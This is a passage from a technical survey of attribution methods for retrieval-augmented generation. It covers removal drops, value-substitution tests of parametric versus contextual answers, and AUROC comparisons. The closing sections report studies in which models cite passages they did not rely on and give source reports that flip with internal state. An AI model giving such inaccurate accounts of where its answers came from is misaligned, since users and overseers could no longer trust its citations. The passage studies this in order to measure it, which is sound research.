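drop with substitutes = v(D) − v((D \ S) ∪ N)

Here N contains the next k documents in the ranking. This keeps the number of documents constant and takes no more evaluations than the ordinary search, but it assumes that the retriever ranks each document separately. A retriever that avoids similar results might return different substitutes for each removal, so one would have to rerun it each time.

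The ordinary removal drop is still the right measure for explaining an existing answer, because the eleventh document was not in the prompt. The version with substitutes suits someone deciding whether to delete a document or pay to keep it. Neither measure covers every later effect. For example, RAGONITE uses earlier answers to rewrite follow-up questions, so a removal that changes one answer could also change what the system retrieves next.

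The result also applies to only one model. When Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the source material, the new passage rankings overlapped with the old ones by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

A system that samples its answers could have written a different response with the same model and prompt, and the search might then have returned different documents. Repeating the search for several sampled answers would show which documents matter for most of them. It would also separate documents that affect the answer's content from those that affect only one wording of it.

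## Checking the reference against other evidence of document use

A document can have a small removal drop because another document repeats its information or because the model learned the fact in training. Removing larger sets of documents together solves the first problem but not the second.

### Dependence on a document and the source of an answer

Suppose a retrieved document states that Paris is the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 with the document and 0.98 without it. The removal drop is only 0.01, but the model may still have copied the answer from the document. Its parametric knowledge is a confounder because it keeps the probability high after the removal either way. A small drop therefore shows that the model didn't need the document to produce the answer, but doesn't show where the answer came from.

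A large drop shows that the answer depended on the document, but the document may not have supplied the fact. Many RAG prompts include an instruction to answer only from the passages. If the remaining passages are irrelevant, "I don't know" may become the more likely answer. The probability of "Paris" might then fall from nearly 1 to 0.02, a drop of 3.9 in natural-log probability, even though the model can name the capital of France without the document.

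*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, but abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. The comparison is not exact, because the model was told to answer only from the passages when it had them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a similar result from Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that in over 60% of cases, an unrelated passage led six models to disregard an answer they could give without it. Scoring the answer with no documents and no such instruction is therefore a useful additional check. If the answer's probability is high in that condition, a large removal drop is weak evidence that the document supplied the fact.

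Two runs can also produce the same answer in different ways. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models simple factual questions, then asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. After answering "Paris", the models named the document as the source if it supported the answer, and their own knowledge if the document was irrelevant. The researchers then copied the saved keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other before asking about the source. Every report switched, although the words in the prompt had not changed. Removing or replacing the document's keys and values at that stage did not switch any of the reports.

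The model's internal state after answering differs between the two runs, even though the answers are identical. Afendulev and colleagues also changed this state while the model was answering, which sometimes changed the source it used. However, they kept only runs in which the answer and the report were as expected, and they do not claim that such reports are generally accurate. The state may record that a supporting document was available rather than that the model used it.

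### Replacing a value throughout the passages

In November 2026, Abbas and colleagues published a test of whether a model takes a claim from the passages or from its memory. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, they label the claim contextual. If it repeats the original value, they label the claim parametric, because that value is no longer in the prompt. They exclude cases where the value appears in the question.

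For example, when the release date of *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the edited passages. But when the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967.

The experiment used five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, plus Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. Each model received 800 questions, with five passages per question. The table gives the share of claims with a clear label that the models made from memory.

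| Model | Labelled claims | Answered from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but Llama did so about twice as often as the Qwen model closest in size. On two other datasets, the rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 4.5% and 2.4%, which represent only four and three claims.

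These rates depend on how believable the false value is. Moving dates by 2 to 5 years instead of the usual 18 to 40 lowered the rate from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Moving them by 120 to 200 years raised the rates to 16.3% and 17.6%. Abbas and colleagues accept that a model is behaving well when it rejects an impossible date, and that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence.

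The text surrounding a false statement also affects whether a model repeats it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. Changing only a date can leave the rest of a passage inconsistent with the new date, so models might answer from memory less often if the whole passage were rewritten.

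The rates could also be too low. A model might answer from memory when the passages agree with its memory but follow the passages when they disagree. The label describes what the model did in the edited prompt, where it had to choose between two values, a choice the original prompt didn't require.

Some details of the procedure had large effects. An earlier version left passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true date in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. Between 19% and 24% of cases had no label because the answer contained neither value. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but objected that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual, and excluding them would raise that model's rate to 20.0%.

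To check the automatic labels, three non-authors each judged the same 120 items from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing those labels. They agreed with the labels 77% to 82% of the time, and with one another 75% to 81% of the time. On the 116 items where the judges reached a majority, it matched the label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the label was contextual but the majority thought the answer came from memory. In 15 of those 18, the model's output followed the passage but included an objection to it.

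This reasonably supports the labels as descriptions of the edited answers, although it covers only one model. It doesn't show where the original answers came from, because the judges saw only the edited passages and the answers to them.

### Whether removal detects answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could predict the labels. If removal reveals the source of an answer, claims from memory should have smaller drops than claims from the passages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random claim from memory as more likely to be from memory than a random claim from the passages. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

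| Score | AUROC across the six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all passages, scoring only the disputed value | 0.695–0.855 | 0.77 |
| Removing all passages, scoring the whole sentence | 0.619–0.751 | 0.70 |
| Removing one passage (largest leave-one-out drop) | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
| ContextCite, Qwen2.5-7B only | 0.507 | |

ContextCite used 64 random ablations per claim and did no better than chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims.

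They explain that deleting a passage and replacing a value in it test different things. Deletion removes the passage's support for every possible value at once, while replacement makes the model choose between two values. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same value, the drop after deletion is small even if the model took its answer from the deleted passage.

The logic is sound. For the film's date, the removal drop from deleting every passage is:

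log P(1977 | original passages) − log P(1977 | no passages)

The label depends on whether the model writes 1977 or 1952 when it is given the edited passages, but neither term in the formula involves those passages. Two models could both give 1977 a probability of 0.95 with the original passages and 0.90 without any, a drop of 0.05. Given the edited passages, one might write the false date, 1952, while the other still writes 1977.

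The results only partly support this explanation. If repetition among the passages were hiding their effect, removing all of them should work better than removing one. It did for every model, and raised the mean AUROC from 0.61 to 0.70. But scoring only the disputed value, still using deletion, raised it further, to 0.77. Part of the weakness therefore comes from averaging over a whole sentence when only the date matters.

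Abbas and colleagues also tried shifting the passages' support towards a competing value. If deletion failed because it does not force a choice, these changes should have worked better. The only informative version that did not reuse the edit behind the labels scored 0.656, while two control versions scored 0.663 and 0.672. This is evidence against that explanation, but from only one attempt.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can know an answer without using that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but only 29 of these (13.2%) were parametric. For the other 191, the model followed the false passage. Among the 205 claims where it could not produce the value unaided, six (2.9%) were parametric. Removing the passages therefore mainly tests whether the model knew the answer. Knowing the answer makes a response from memory more likely,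 but usually isn't enough to determine whether the model relied on memory or the passage.

### What the results imply for exhaustive search

Abbas and colleagues did not search every set of passages, so their results for leave-one-out and ContextCite do not apply directly to exhaustive removal. They did test removing all five passages, the only set at k = 5, which gave AUROCs of 0.619 to 0.751. Removing two to four passages together might work better than removing one at a time when passages repeat the same evidence. Scoring all 32 subsets of five passages would take half as many evaluations as ContextCite's 64 ablations.

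The search could return the right documents even if that experiment gave a poor AUROC. AUROC compares drops across different questions, while the search compares sets of documents for the same question. If parametric knowledge reduced every drop for an easy question by a similar proportion, the AUROC could be poor while the order of the sets stayed the same. The labels also don't show which document supplied a value, because the edit changes every copy of it.

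The results show that the size of the largest drop does not reliably measure how much of an answer came from the documents. When that drop is close to zero, knowing which removal set is optimal gives little evidence of which document the model read.

A more direct check would change the value only in the documents that the search returned. If the model then gives the false value, those documents were enough to change its answer. If it keeps the original value, the experimenter could edit the remaining copies too. If the answer then changed, that would suggest that the search had missed a relevant copy, while no change would suggest that the model was relying on memory or rejecting the false value. However, the first stage puts contradictory documents in the same prompt, which might itself affect the answer.

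### Labels for passages that contain the answer

Human relevance labels, which MaxShapley matched closely, are another possible check, but they mark whether a document supports the answer, not whether the model used it. Automatic scorers can't dependably replace human judgments of support. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) compared eight of them with human labels in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* A model trained to check entailment had an AUROC of 0.90 on one dataset of short claims but 0.53 on one of long answers. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, had an AUROC of 0.69 on the first and 0.91 on the second.

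*The Laws of Context Allocation* (August 2026) used labels of this kind to validate a causal probe, which is the leave-one-out score divided by the number of tokens in the response. Each test prompt contained two documents with different correct answers, plus distractors. A document counted as containing an answer if it included the answer's exact words.

When the distractors came from unrelated queries, simple measures of similarity to the question had AUROCs close to 1 with 24 documents, compared with 0.829 for the probe. The probe outperformed these measures when the distractors were about the same query but contained no answer. With three documents, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.444 for BM25, a standard measure based on shared words, and 0.484 for vector similarity. With 24 documents, the probe still scored 0.824.

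A second test covered 1,200 conditions in which other documents repeated the answers. It measured the share of designed answers that appeared in a method's top documents, counting any copy of an answer.

| Ranking | Share of answers covered | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out by deletion | 0.792 | 0.144 |
| Leave-one-out by replacement with neutral text | 0.782 | 0.134 |
| ContextCite | 0.753 | 0.105 |
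| Random | 0.648 | 0 |

Leave-one-out covered about 4 percentage points more of the answers than ContextCite. Random ranking does well here because any copy is acceptable, so leave-one-out closed only 41% of the gap between random and perfect coverage, and ContextCite closed 30%. The similar results for deletion and replacement suggest that changes in length and position mattered little.

*The Laws of Context Allocation* describes the constructed prompts as causal ground truth, which is too strong a description. The construction determines which documents contain an answer, but not whether the model used them. If the model could give one of the answers without the document containing it, a low score for that document would count as an error even if it accurately measured the document's influence.

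This also explains how leave-one-out could score above 0.8 here but at most 0.667 for Abbas and colleagues. A method can be good at distinguishing documents that contain the answer from those that don't, but poor at telling whether the model took an answer from its documents or from memory.

### Invented facts and facts the model does not know

Using invented facts, as Nematov and colleagues did in their constructed cases, removes most of the confounding, as long as the question does not give the answer away. But such a test leaves out the competition between the model's memory and the documents that occurs with real questions. Short documents written for an experiment also usually overlap less and contain fewer errors than most web pages. An attribution method that does well on questions about invented countries could therefore still fail on questions about real ones. Conversely, *In RAG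 We Trust?* warns that its results for facts the model knew may not hold for facts outside the training data.

A compromise is to use real documents but keep only questions that the model cannot answer without them. For Qwen2.5-7B, this would have reduced the share of parametric claims from 8.2% to 2.9%. The remaining questions would be more obscure than average, but a small drop would be easier to interpret.

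### Correct citations without influence

A model's own citations are a doubtful further check, as the earlier planting tests showed. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or the way the model reaches it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Value substitution tests the first condition, and planting words from an answer in other documents tests the second.

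Correct citations can fail both tests. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger Qwen and Llama models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. With the original passages, many of those citations would have been correct because the document would have stated the right date, but the model would have given the same date without it.

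Checking for entailment did not separate the two groups either, with a mean AUROC of 0.51. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they have written. That is a good explanation for ordinary prompts but not for the edited ones. None of the 35 parametric claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage containing the date the claim gave, whereas 96.5% of the cited contextual claims did. A checker that compared dates would have separated the groups almost perfectly, so the low AUROC is partly due to a weak checker.

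Citation tests also need controls. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that a model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. This doesn't by itself show unfaithful citation, because the researchers had chosen passages the model already cited, and it cited them every time when nothing was planted. When they counted only citations for the matching claim, the rates were 11% to 20%.

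They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The rewards did not depend on whether the agents cited the passage an answer came from, so training did not encourage more faithful citation.

Van Dort and Heuss provide the most direct evidence that a model's citations can change independently of its answers. They changed the strength of components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affect its citations. Strengthening one set by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening another set by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. If a citation can appear or disappear while the answer stays the same, its presence is poor evidence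 that the document produced the answer.
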